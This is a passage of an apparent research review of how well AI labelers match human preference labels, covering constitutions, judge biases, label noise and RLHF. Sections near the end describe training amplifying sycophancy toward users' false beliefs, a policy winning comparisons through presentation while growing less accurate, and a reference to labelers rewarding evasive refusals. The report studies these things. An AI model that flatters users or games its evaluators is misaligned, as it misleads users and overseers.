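Average agreement with the human choices was 57.8%, not far above guessing. Among single principles, agreement was lowest (51.1%) for one against forming a relationship with the user and highest (62.5%) for one about caring for people close to you. Some of this 11-point range probably depends on whether a principle was relevant to the responses being compared. For example, a warning against giving financial advice, which scored 51.3%, is no help in choosing between two recipes.

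But two of the top three principles were about caring for loved ones, which also has little to do with most chatbot conversations. Perhaps a narrow prohibition interferes with the labeler's general judgment of which answer is better, while a warmly worded principle does not. For helpfulness, simply asking for the better answer produced one of the highest figures, 68.5%.

Wording also seemed to matter. Positive principles, such as choosing the most reliable response, had 27% higher odds of matching the human choice than negative ones, such as choosing the least unreliable. That would raise an agreement rate of 55% to about 61%. But some of the principles Kyrychenko and colleagues compared also differed in content, which may explain part of the gap.

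Many of the principles were also redundant. Kyrychenko and colleagues grouped principles that tended to lead to the same choice of response and found six clusters. Removing duplicates and principles that didn't fit stably into a cluster left 14 of the original 185.

### Working backwards from labels to principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the usual process. Instead of using principles to produce labels, they started with labels and searched for principles that would reproduce them. If p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that model M gives when prompted with constitution c, the aim is to find the c that maximizes

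agreement(p_o, p_M(c)),

with no more than n principles in c. The method has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair and its label, and proposes short principles that might explain the choice.
2. A program turns the principles into numerical vectors and clusters those with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each cluster at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second or neither.
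5. The program drops principles that seldom apply or don't help, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the best few, usually five.

A language model then uses the finished constitution to label the pairs again. The test is how often the new labels match the originals, preferably on pairs that were not used to find the principles.

The researchers first tried artificial labels based on arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 38% of these labels without a constitution and 87% with one. So the method can recover a rule that the labeler would not follow by default, at least on 30 simple pairs it had already seen.

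### No principles, fitted principles and reversed ones

The more important test used AlpacaEval, a public set of 648 pairs with four human labels each. Findeis and colleagues fitted one constitution to the majority human labels and another to the same labels with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The table shows all the results converted to agreement with the original human labels. A dash marks a combination the researchers didn't report.

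| Labeler and number of test pairs | No principles | Fitted to human labels | Fitted to reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 65 | 73% | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 65 | 65% | 67% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus, 65 | 76% | – | 41% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 65 | 63% | – | 40% |
| GPT-4o, 324 | 66% | – | 39% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 324 | 54% | – | 46% |

GPT-4o matched the human labels slightly better with no principles than with principles fitted to those labels. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a short list replaced the model's more detailed sense of what people prefer. Principles fitted to the reversed labels lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels by 39 points on the small test set and 27 on the larger one. GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement changed much less, though it used principles that GPT-4o had written. How much principles change the labels therefore depends on the labeler as well as on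 the principles.

Findeis and colleagues also reversed the labels that GPT-4o gave with no principles, and these matched the reversed human labels 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the fitted constitution. A labeler could therefore do well on this test by working out which response it would normally prefer and choosing the other, so the large drop doesn't show that GPT-4o gets its judgments from the principles. The researchers suggest that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona" that applies even to pairs the principles don't cover.

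The prompts also differed. The prompt with a constitution told the labeler that it must follow the rules and choose at random when none applied, while the prompt without one asked for the output people would prefer. Some of the change may come from this difference in instructions.

A comparison between two groups of people is closer to a real dispute over principles. The PRISM study had found that people born in one region liked the model Mistral 7B more than average, and that people born in another disliked Llama 2 7B. Findeis and colleagues derived a constitution, or list of principles, from each group's choices. The first group's principles favored concise answers, and the second group's often favored detail. On the second group's pairs, GPT-4o matched 57% of the human labels when given no principles, 61% when given that group's own principles and 38% when given the other group's.

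A disagreement about length can therefore change agreement by more than 20 points. The samples had only 30 and 80 pairs, and the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs they had used to find them. They had also selected pairs on which the first group always chose Mistral and the second always rejected Llama, so a principle could reproduce those choices by describing little more than one model's style.

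### A constitution and the model that applies it

Even when everyone accepts the same principles, someone has to decide how to resolve conflicts between them. Suppose a constitution favors accuracy, brevity and warmth, and one response is more accurate while the other is shorter and warmer. A majority vote across the principles would select the second response, while a labeler that prioritizes accuracy would select the first.

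*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a 2026 successor to the work of Findeis and colleagues, treats a constitution and the method of applying it as a single system. The researchers tested six language models on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (a collection of choices that users made between chatbots). They kept the same set of up to 30 principles and compared two ways of applying it. In one, a language model read the whole constitution and picked a winner. In the other, a program counted one vote per applicable principle.

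They also refined the principles by dropping weak candidates early and having a model rewrite middling ones, using examples where each principle had succeeded and failed. One of the original principles was to prefer bullet points. A typical refined principle is to prefer the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy.

| Measure, on held-out pairs | Original principles | Refined principles |
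|---|---|---|
| Language model's agreement with human labels | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote's agreement with human labels | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the language model and the majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between two models applying one principle | 72.2% | 73.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 67% and 66% for the two refined accuracies, slightly above the detailed results.)

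With the original principles, the language model and the vote gave different labels on more than a quarter of pairs, and the language model matched people more often. The researchers argue that it could ignore vague principles, add missing criteria and settle conflicts using its own preferences, so some of its accuracy came from the model rather than the constitution. Refining the principles nearly closed the gap in accuracy, but the two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs.

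The last row of the table covers an earlier stage, in which models apply one principle at a time. It counts only cases where both models marked the principle as applicable. With the original principles, the two models chose different responses in about 28% of those cases. But a single model asked twice gave different answers about 19.5% of the time, so much of the disagreement is noise. If each model has a usual answer in each case and departs from it at random, these figures imply that two models' usual answers differ in about one case in seven.

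People have the same difficulty combining criteria. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied 23 cases, nearly all chosen because of disagreement, and found that pairs of raters gave the same answer on 92% of single-attribute comparisons but chose the same overall winner only 62% of the time. They mostly agreed on how the responses differed but disagreed on which differences mattered more. A constitution that lists good qualities without ranking them does not resolve that disagreement.

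*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed definitions reduced disagreement between models by up to 57 times when they sorted conversations into categories. The models also followed the definitions more faithfully than human annotators did. Most of the remaining disagreements involved ambiguous cases in which more than one provision applied. The result is evidence that models can follow written rules instead of their own habits, although sorting conversations is easier to specify than choosing the better of two answers.

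### Whether fitted principles justify the labels

A developer who fits a constitution to crowd labels can't use it to justify those labels, because a different constitution can fit the opposite labels almost as well. The method of Findeis and colleagues found principles with which GPT-4o matched 68% of the human labels, and others with which it matched 66% of the same labels reversed.

The fitted principles may also predict people's choices without being the principles people used. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini led to almost identical accuracy (65.7% and 66.0%), but their principles differed. DeepSeek's included showing understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow.

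Some principles that match human labels are plainly bad advice. One is to choose the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of the pairs that Findeis and colleagues tested from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and where it applied, it matched the human choice 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM. Presumably nobody set out to reward excess length, and raters may have wanted the extra information that long answers tend to contain. The principle is useful as a warning about the labels, but it can't justify them.

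In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) show how a single label can mislead. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two responses asked what this meant. The rater preferred the longer one, explaining in writing that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, particularly in asking the user to rephrase in English. The label alone might suggest that the rater preferred more detail.

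Labels also can't reveal principles that the pairs never tested. In one dataset, only 0.7% of the written reasons for choices mentioned fairness and 2.5% mentioned safety. When people in PRISM described how AI should behave in general, the figures were 11.5% and 10.7%. Bell and colleagues built one constitution from both the reasons and the general statements, and compared it with another fitted to labels alone. Of 51 participants, 43 rated the first more morally grounded and two preferred the fitted one.

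That result shows that people notice when a constitution leaves out ethics, but it is weaker evidence that they have thought hard about the principles. When 50 other participants rated the principles one at a time, both sets averaged about 4.5 out of 5 for personal use. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, which could explain such uniform approval. The paper proposes checking whether people give the same answer to two equivalent wordings.

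A principle that fits the crowd's labels well can still help justify them. If there are independent reasons to value accuracy, and a principle of accuracy predicts the crowd's choices on new pairs, then the crowd has probably been rewarding something worthwhile. Without those reasons, the fit would show only that the labels are consistent with accuracy.

The objection to fitted principles also doesn't apply directly to Constitutional AI, which used written principles instead of deriving them from harm labels, so its AI labels could have disagreed with the crowd's. But a labeler given no principles, or simply asked for the better answer, often matches the crowd's labels about as well. Only the pairs on which a constitution changes the labeler's choice could show its value, and a developer needs some reason other than agreement with the crowd to think that the new choices are better.

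## Where AI labels and human labels disagree

An AI labeler that matches human labels on 78% of pairs disagrees on the other 22%, and those disagreements can have very different causes. The two responses may be almost equally good, so either label is nearly arbitrary. The AI labeler may have been influenced by something irrelevant, such as which response came first. It may have weighted the same qualities differently than the person did. Or the label may depend on something that models and people judge differently, such as what would change someone's mind. Whether a disagreement is evidence about the AI labeler's independence depends on its cause.

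### Close pairs

Two labelers with the same standard will disagree about half the time when the responses are nearly equal. If each has a 55% chance of picking response A, they agree on 50.5% of such pairs (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45). If each has a 95% chance, they agree on 90.5%.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human judgments of grammar corrections. Three AI judges from different developers (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3) each chose the better of two corrections of the same sentence. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the AI judges had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split two to one. Each person could pick either correction or say the choice was difficult, and the researchers counted a consensus when at least three of the four picked the same correction.

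People reached a consensus on 31 of the unanimous pairs but only 19 of the split ones, so the pairs that divided the AI judges also tended to divide people. When people did agree, the AI choice matched their consensus on 24 of the 31 unanimous pairs (77.4%) and 11 of the 19 split pairs (57.9%). With so few pairs, the gap of about 20 points has a standard error of about 14 points and could be due to chance.

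Ryu and colleagues found a similar pattern on corrections that other people had already compared. Individual judges matched the human choice on 75.5% to 80.5% of pairs, and when all three judges agreed, they matched it on 83.1% of pairs. These figures imply that the judges split on about a fifth of the pairs and their majority matched the human choice on only about 62% of those.

Random errors on nearly tied pairs don't help determine whether an AI labeler applies principles independently or has learned the crowd's tastes. Both kinds of labeler would often disagree with the human labels on these pairs. Even one that had learned the crowd's tastes perfectly would do so, because another member of the crowd might have chosen differently. Collecting the labels again would help identify random disagreements, since they would appear on different pairs, while disagreements with a consistent cause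 would mostly recur on the same ones.

Random errors also do limited damage in training, as the results with the smallest PaLM 2 labeler suggested, and when two responses are nearly tied, the one wrongly preferred is only slightly worse. Ryu and colleagues discarded the split pairs before training their own reward model. This cleans the data but also raises the measured agreement, as does the confidence filter in Google's study.

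### Position, length and the labeler's own style

A consistent bias doesn't average out the way random errors do. Position bias is the easiest to detect because a developer can reverse the order of the responses and ask the AI for a new label.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, showed 13 models pairs of short Python programs in both orders. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in style, for example in how many comments they contained. A model choosing at random would pick the same program both times in half the cases. GPT-5-mini did so in 63%, Llama 3 70B in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Qwen3-8B never did, because it always chose by position. Since both programs worked, many pairs were probably closely matched, which makes position more likely to affect the choice.

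Position bias can also make a model look consistent. The researchers asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal" and "extensive" commenting, and separately between the two programs. Qwen3-8B's choices matched 90% of the time, but only because it usually picked the option in the same position both times.

The usual correction for position bias is to average the results from both response orders, as Google's researchers did with PaLM 2. A stricter one is to discard any judgment that changes with the order. *JudgeProfile* does this when it compares individual qualities of responses, such as clarity. Its main analysis also leaves out two small Qwen models that chose the response shown second about 80% of the time.

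Length bias is harder to correct because people often prefer longer responses too, sometimes for good reason. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a simple classifier on only the lengths of the two responses. It predicted 62% of the human labels on MT-Bench and 59% on Chatbot Arena, both better than chance.

The effect of length depends heavily on the dataset. In *JudgeProfile*, picking the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset labeled by AI, but only 27% in a dataset labeled using a benchmark's own criteria. The responses in the two datasets also differ, so the whole gap can't be attributed to AI labelers favoring length.

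A clearer test uses pairs in which the better response looks worse on the surface. LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels, includes a set of these adversarial pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on the benchmark. The judges' median accuracy was 89% on the easy pairs, but their average accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 48.3% when the responses were shown in one order and 45.6% after averaging over both orders. Accuracy fell because averaging removed the effect of choosing by position, which is right half the time, but not the effect of choosing the longer response, which is right less than half the time when the shorter one is usually better.

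Telling an AI judge to ignore length and position improves its accuracy only a little. Across six judges and four benchmarks, average accuracy was 56.8% without any correction, 60.0% after averaging judgments over both response orders, and 61.7% with that instruction. Another approach is to adjust for length afterwards, as Google's researchers did by estimating win rates at equal length.

Self-preference is a labeler's tendency to favor its own responses or others in a similar style. Mukherjee and Sitaram cite research from 2024 that documents it, but their own experiments measure only position and length bias. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may really be better, so a fair test has to compare how often the model prefers its own responses with how often people prefer them.

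The grammar study includes a small test of this kind. GPT-4o wrote fluent rewrites of the sentences, and one of the three AI judges came from the same developer. People reached a consensus on 12 pairs that compared a rewrite with another kind of correction. They preferred the rewrite in 10 of these pairs, and the AI judges preferred it in 8. This gives no sign that the AI judges were biased towards machine-written rewrites, but a bias could easily go undetected in a sample of 12 pairs.

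The usual safeguard against self-preference is to use labelers from a different model family. Self-preference is a smaller problem in ordinary RLAIF, where the same policy writes both responses and authorship gives neither an advantage. A labeler could still favor the response closer to its own style, and training would then push the policy towards that style.

### What the biases look like inside a model

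Mukherjee and Sitaram also looked for the biases inside 41 of the 50 judges by changing parts of each model's internal state while it was running.

Position bias depended partly on a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of the text. Switching off the heads with the largest effect reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for heads chosen at random. Switching off heads identified on one benchmark also reduced the bias by about half on others.

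Length bias appeared as a direction in the model's internal state, much like the value direction in Young's hypothesis. Removing that direction reduced the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter responses, but didn't improve agreement with human labels.

The researchers then tested whether a model's internal state contained unused information that could have improved its choice. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes this state as input, to predict the human label. The table gives the average accuracy over 50 judges.

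| Benchmark | Length alone | Judge's choice, one order | Judge's choice, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe's advantage is largest where length alone predicts the label well, so it may simply have learned that shorter responses win on LLMBar. Removing the influence of length and eight other surface features lowered its accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 84.6% to 68.6%. That is still above the 50.7% scored by a probe trained on shuffled labels, so the judges did encode something about what people preferred beyond those features. On Anthropic's dialogue data, which resembles the labels developers train on, averaging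 over both response orders worked better than the probe.

These judges were open-weight models of very different sizes, and the strongest current labelers may be less easily misled. The researchers also leave open whether the judges used the information the probe found, which may have been in the internal state without affecting the choice.

When a response's position determines its label, the labeler has neither applied a principle nor reproduced a human judgment about the content, which counts against both main explanations of agreement. The probe somewhat supports the skeptics because it shows that a model can encode human preferences that its labels don't reflect. But it can't show that the human labels are right, because it was trained on them and would also learn any consistent mistakes in them.

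### Different weights on the same qualities

Like the human raters in *JudgeProfile*, AI judges can agree about how two responses differ and still choose different winners. To measure how often this happens, the researchers asked 21 AI judges to pick an overall winner in each of 50,013 pairs of responses and, in separate prompts, to say which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and detail.

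Judges that picked opposite winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, the judges compared two responses that suggested home workouts. All 19 judges in the main analysis found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found response A more insightful. Overall, 8 judges preferred A and 11 preferred B.

The 85.9% figure overstates how much the judges agree. It includes only comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When the judges picked opposite winners, about 22% of the attribute comparisons met this condition. Without this filter, they agreed about attributes no more often than about winners. They also agreed less on some of the most important attributes, with 66% agreement on whether the final answer was correct and 64% on factual accuracy. Some of the apparent differences in taste are therefore disagreements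 about facts.

To see how much of the disagreement came from weighting, the researchers kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset. Nine of the 17 datasets had human labels, two had AI labels and six had labels set by benchmarks. The new weights raised average agreement with labels on held-out pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%, removing about a sixth of the disagreement, and all 21 judges improved. The rest could come from noise, from different views of the attributes or from ways of combining them that fixed weights can't capture.

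For most judges, a written rubric raised agreement with human labels less than fitted weights did. The researchers gave four judges a rubric of the six most influential attributes, and agreement rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Fitting weights to the same six attributes raised it by 2.5 to 4.8 points.

When two labelers agree on the facts but weigh them differently, neither has made a mistake that the other could correct. One example may be the preference of Anthropic's crowdworkers for evasive refusals, which anyone could see were safe but unhelpful. A developer can decide that helpfulness should count for more, but can't derive that decision from the AI labels.

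Each judge's weights were very similar when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.61. Like the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models, these differences are evidence against AI labelers reproducing a common human standard.

### Matching a group without matching its members

The study of code preferences shows a different way agreement can mislead. Mokhova and colleagues collected ratings of 2,944 pairs of programs from 73 people with software engineering backgrounds. Three people rated each pair on a six-point scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). The programs in a pair differed in commenting, computational complexity, readability or modularity (how far the code is divided into reusable parts).

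Of the five models that rated the same pairs, GPT-5-mini came closest to the experts in how often it used each point on the scale. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the experts was 0.12, where zero means that the two distributions are identical. The other four models mostly used the ends of the scale, and their divergences were between 0.28 and 0.72.

On individual pairs, however, GPT-5-mini's rating differed from the experts' average by 1.85 points. Random ratings would differ by 1.5 points when the experts' average was 2.5, and by about 1.8 when it was 1. GPT-5-mini's result therefore suggests little ability to predict which program the experts would prefer. Qwen3-Coder-30B had a much less realistic distribution (0.39), but its ratings differed from the experts' average by only 1.25 points.

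A model can match the distribution of experts' ratings and still get individual ratings wrong, because a distribution doesn't record which rating belongs to which pair. Suppose experts strongly prefer the commented version of half the programs and the uncommented version of the other half. A model that gets every pair backwards would produce the same distribution.

The experts didn't agree closely with one another either. Two experts who rated the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, while two people choosing uniformly at random from the six possible ratings would differ by 1.94. No labeler can match all the experts when they differ this much. GPT-5-mini's 1.85 isn't directly comparable to the 1.74, because it measures distance from the experts' average rating, which is usually smaller than distance from a single expert.

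Some disagreements involved mistakes, not just differences of taste. The researchers examined 20 pairs of programs that differed in computational complexity and on which at least one expert disagreed with GPT-5-mini. Sometimes the model judged a program by its average speed while the expert judged it by the worst case, and either can be reasonable. In other cases the model chose an inefficient program because the code looked simpler, or failed to account for well-known facts about how fast an algorithm runs.

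In the same study, the researchers asked models to state a preference in words, then showed them the two programs in a new conversation. GPT-5-mini picked the program that fitted its stated preference only 25% of the time, compared with 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. Random choices would give 50%, so the models tended to choose the opposite of their stated preferences. The researchers had not told the models to follow those preferences, as a constitution would, but the result is still a problem for written principles because it shows that a model's endorsement of a principle is poor evidence of how it will label.

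### What changes someone's mind

To produce a preference label, a rater compares two texts. Predicting whether an argument will persuade a particular person is harder, because the answer also depends on what that person already believes.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared AI and human labels using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with a delta symbol. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one that had not. Eight models played the original poster, reading one reply at a time and deciding whether it had changed "their" view.

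Cohen's kappa between the models and the posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since exactly half the replies had earned a delta, the models matched the posters on 54% to 59% of replies. Kappa between two models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, so even the least similar pair agreed with each other slightly more than any model agreed with the posters.

Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both people and models. Replies that introduced words not found in the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Purely emotional appeals persuaded 42% of the people who received them, while models accepted 24% on average, but there were only about 60 such replies.

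The models' answers also depended heavily on the role they were given. All eight were harder to persuade when predicting the original poster's reaction as an outside observer than when playing the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had not earned a delta when it played the poster, but only about 17% as an observer. Its two sets of answers matched on 41% of replies.

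Chen and colleagues didn't ask other people to make the same predictions, so the low agreement doesn't show that the models are worse than other humans at predicting which replies posters marked as convincing. A stranger reading the forum might also do little better than chance. The labels are noisy too. Some posters may have found a reply partly convincing without marking it, or changed their minds only after further discussion.

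Missing information could also explain why the models agreed with one another more than with the posters. Suppose a reader can correctly predict the poster's reaction from the text of a reply 60% of the time at best. Two models that both make the best possible prediction will agree with each other on every reply but with the posters on only 60%. A common outlook learned from similar training data would produce the same pattern, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, the result is a reason not to treat an AI label as a substitute for one particular person's reaction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary preference labels, which record a reader's judgment rather than whether the reader's mind has changed.

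### Judging a person's character

Moral judgments are closer to the judgments an AI labeler must make when it follows a constitution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models judge a person who has done more than one thing in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* Ten models first compared people who were each described by one act, and the results gave each act a rating like those used for chess players. The models then compared people who were each described by two acts.

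All ten models rated people with an extreme virtue higher than the sum of their acts would predict. On the study's scale, saving a stranger from a burning building is an extreme virtue, returning a lost wallet is a minor one, and punching a friend during an argument is a minor wrong. The models rated people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong 35 points above people with two minor virtues, even though the ratings of their separate acts added up to almost the same total.

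Twenty-five people judged ten of these comparisons. Five were clear cases, such as two extreme virtues against two minor ones, and participants chose the person the models rated higher in 91.2% of their answers. The other five set an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues. Here participants chose the person the models rated higher in only 62.4% of their answers, and two participants agreed with each other only about half the time. The models all rated the same person higher in every comparison.

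Most participants agreed with the models on each of the ten comparisons, with majorities of 56% to 72% on the contested five. The models therefore matched the majority view but didn't reflect the disagreement among participants.

The study may exaggerate this difference, because it compares single answers from people with ratings that combine many answers from each model. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a model that rates one person 35 points above another would still choose the lower-rated person in about 45% of direct comparisons. Asking each model the same ten questions many times would show whether it had firmer preferences than the participants.

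If an AI labeler chooses the same way every time on a question that divides people, a reward model trained on its labels would learn that one answer is almost always preferred. Soft labels, which record the labeler's probability for each answer, could preserve some of the uncertainty, but only if those probabilities reflect how divided people are.

### What a high average can hide

Overall agreement was 76.8% on the moral comparisons, half of which were clear and half contested. If 90% had been clear, the same agreement rates for each kind would have given about 88% overall.

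Overall agreement can also conceal bias. Suppose an AI judge matches human labels on 89% of ordinary pairs but only 46% of pairs where the worse response looks better. If such pairs make up 5% of a test set, overall agreement is about 87%, only two points lower than on ordinary pairs, even though the judge does worse than chance on the misleading ones. A policy could exploit that weakness during training.

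Agreement rates reported separately for different kinds of response pairs would be more informative than a single average. Useful groups include pairs where the AI labeler picks the same response in either order, pairs where the two responses are similar in length, and pairs where several people agree on which response is better.

Adding more AI judges is a less reliable check. In the grammar study, the three judges matched existing human labels on 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of pairs. If the human labels were all correct and the judges' mistakes were independent, the judges would have been unanimous on about 47% of pairs and right on 98% of those. Their actual results imply that they were unanimous on about 80% of pairs, and they matched the human label on only 83% of those.

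Shared mistakes among the AI judges would explain this, but so would errors in the human labels. If 17% of the human labels were wrong and each judge was independently right on about 91% of pairs, the judges would be unanimous on about 76% of pairs and match the human label on 83% of those. The two explanations predict almost the same results, even though the judges' unanimity would be poor evidence if they share mistakes and excellent evidence if the human labels are at fault.

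AI labelers probably share some biases, as Hossain and colleagues found among other AI judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a bias direction taken from one judge could shift another judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues found that models from different developers also tended to depart from simple addition on the same people, with an average correlation of 0.57.

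## Whether similar labels produce similar models

Two AI labelers can each match the human labels on 78% of pairs and still train different policies, because the agreement rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose the human labels are right, the first labeler errs on a random 22% of pairs, and the second errs on the 22% of pairs where the worse response is longer. The first labeler's mistakes push the policy in no particular direction and partly cancel out over many pairs, while the second's all teach it to write longer responses.

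### Random errors

If people choose response A with probability p and a labeler flips a random share e of their choices, A wins with probability

e + (1 − 2e) × p.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. If the labeler flips 20% of the choices at random, A still wins 74% of the time, and if it flips 40%, A wins 58%. A reward model with enough data would still rank A higher in both cases. But at the 40% flip rate, A's lead over an even split falls from 40 points to 8, and detecting it takes at least 25 times as many labels. Random errors should therefore do little harm when they are rare and much more as their rate approaches 50%.

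Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's choices as correct, introduced errors into them, and trained a small language model on the resulting labels. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the starting model more than half the time.

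Newer experiments are consistent with this. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports that one model's win rate on Anthropic's dialogue data fell from 85.4% with no flipped labels to 80.4% with 20% flipped and 69.8% with 40%. With a variant of DPO designed to resist label errors, its win rates were 88.2%, 88.2% and 81.6%.

Gao and colleagues also tried concentrating the errors on close pairs. This made no significant difference, and they concluded that the rate of errors matters rather than their type. However, none of their simulated labelers consistently favored a feature such as length, so the conclusion doesn't cover biased labelers.

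### Consistent errors

Optimization can enlarge a consistent error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. In idealized training, the policy's new probability of writing a response y is proportional to

(old probability of y) × e^(k × r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward model's score and k is the strength of the optimization. A behavior becomes more common if it goes with high scores among the responses that the starting model already writes. For small k, the change is about k times the covariance between the behavior and the score.

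Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and labelers prefer the endorsing response to the correcting one on 60% of pairs. If the responses are otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the endorsing ones about 0.4 points higher. The odds of endorsement start at 0.25 and grow by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of k, so the policy endorses the false belief 65% of the time at k = 5 and 94% at k = 10. If the labelers chose at random on these pairs, the scores would be equal and the rate would stay at 20%.

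If such pairs were rare, the overall agreement rate would hardly differ between the biased and random labelers, because the biased ones are right on 40% of these pairs and the random ones on 50%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such biases are by using public reward models to score responses to many questions that contained a user's mistake. For each question, they scored 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the model more sycophantic on the questions where endorsement scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

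They trace the problem to human labelers and see it as an argument for feedback from rules or models. But the mathematics doesn't depend on who gives the labels, so an AI labeler with the same 60% preference would produce the same policy.

### When people prefer the less accurate policy

In *HRLAIF*, a study at the Chinese company Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to label responses to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, then had people check 500 pairs in each main category. The AI labels matched the manual ones on 78% of pairs in open question answering, but on only 56% in math and 48% in multiple-choice questions, the latter about the rate expected by chance. The labeler tended to favor detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong.

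The researchers trained a model with 13 billion parameters on these labels. Evaluators who didn't know which model wrote each response then compared its responses with the starting model's on 240 new prompts. They also judged whether each response was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| Policy | Satisfactory responses | Preference score against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 50% |
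| AI labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| AI labels, middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| AI labels, late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Hybrid labels, middle of training | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the new policy's responses but found fewer of them satisfactory. Most of its wins came from better presentation of answers that were already good enough. Both models correctly gave the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, but the new policy won by showing the calculation. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, the new policy added a long, inaccurate commentary, and the evaluators marked the response unsatisfactory.

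The number of satisfactory responses fell by 11 out of 240, which could be chance. But the average score on automatic tests of knowledge, math and coding also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, which makes a real decline more likely. An equal win rate, like the one between RLAIF and RLHF in the Google study, could hide a decline of this kind.

The hybrid method changed how GPT-3.5 labeled math and multiple-choice questions. The method compared each response's final answer with a known correct answer and ranked correct responses above wrong ones. Pairs of wrong responses gave no training signal. Between two correct responses, GPT-3.5 chose the one with better reasoning. The labels now matched manual ones on 80% of math pairs and 82% of multiple-choice pairs, at about 10% extra cost. The researchers also added 1,000 pairs that contrasted a harmful response with a harmless rewrite.

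After the same 360 steps, the policy trained on hybrid labels averaged 47.3 on the automatic tests, the same as the starting model. Evaluators found 75% of its multiple-choice responses satisfactory, up from 60%, but with 20 prompts per category, that is a gain of three responses. Better labels brought no visible gain in math, where the share of satisfactory responses stayed at 25%. The score on a standard math test improved somewhat with the original labels but not with the hybrid ones. Even within a category, more accurate labels didn't reliably produce a more accurate policy.

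The method works where someone can supply the right answer in advance, so it adds outside knowledge to AI labels. It helps less with questions of tone or harm.

### Labels for a simulated walker

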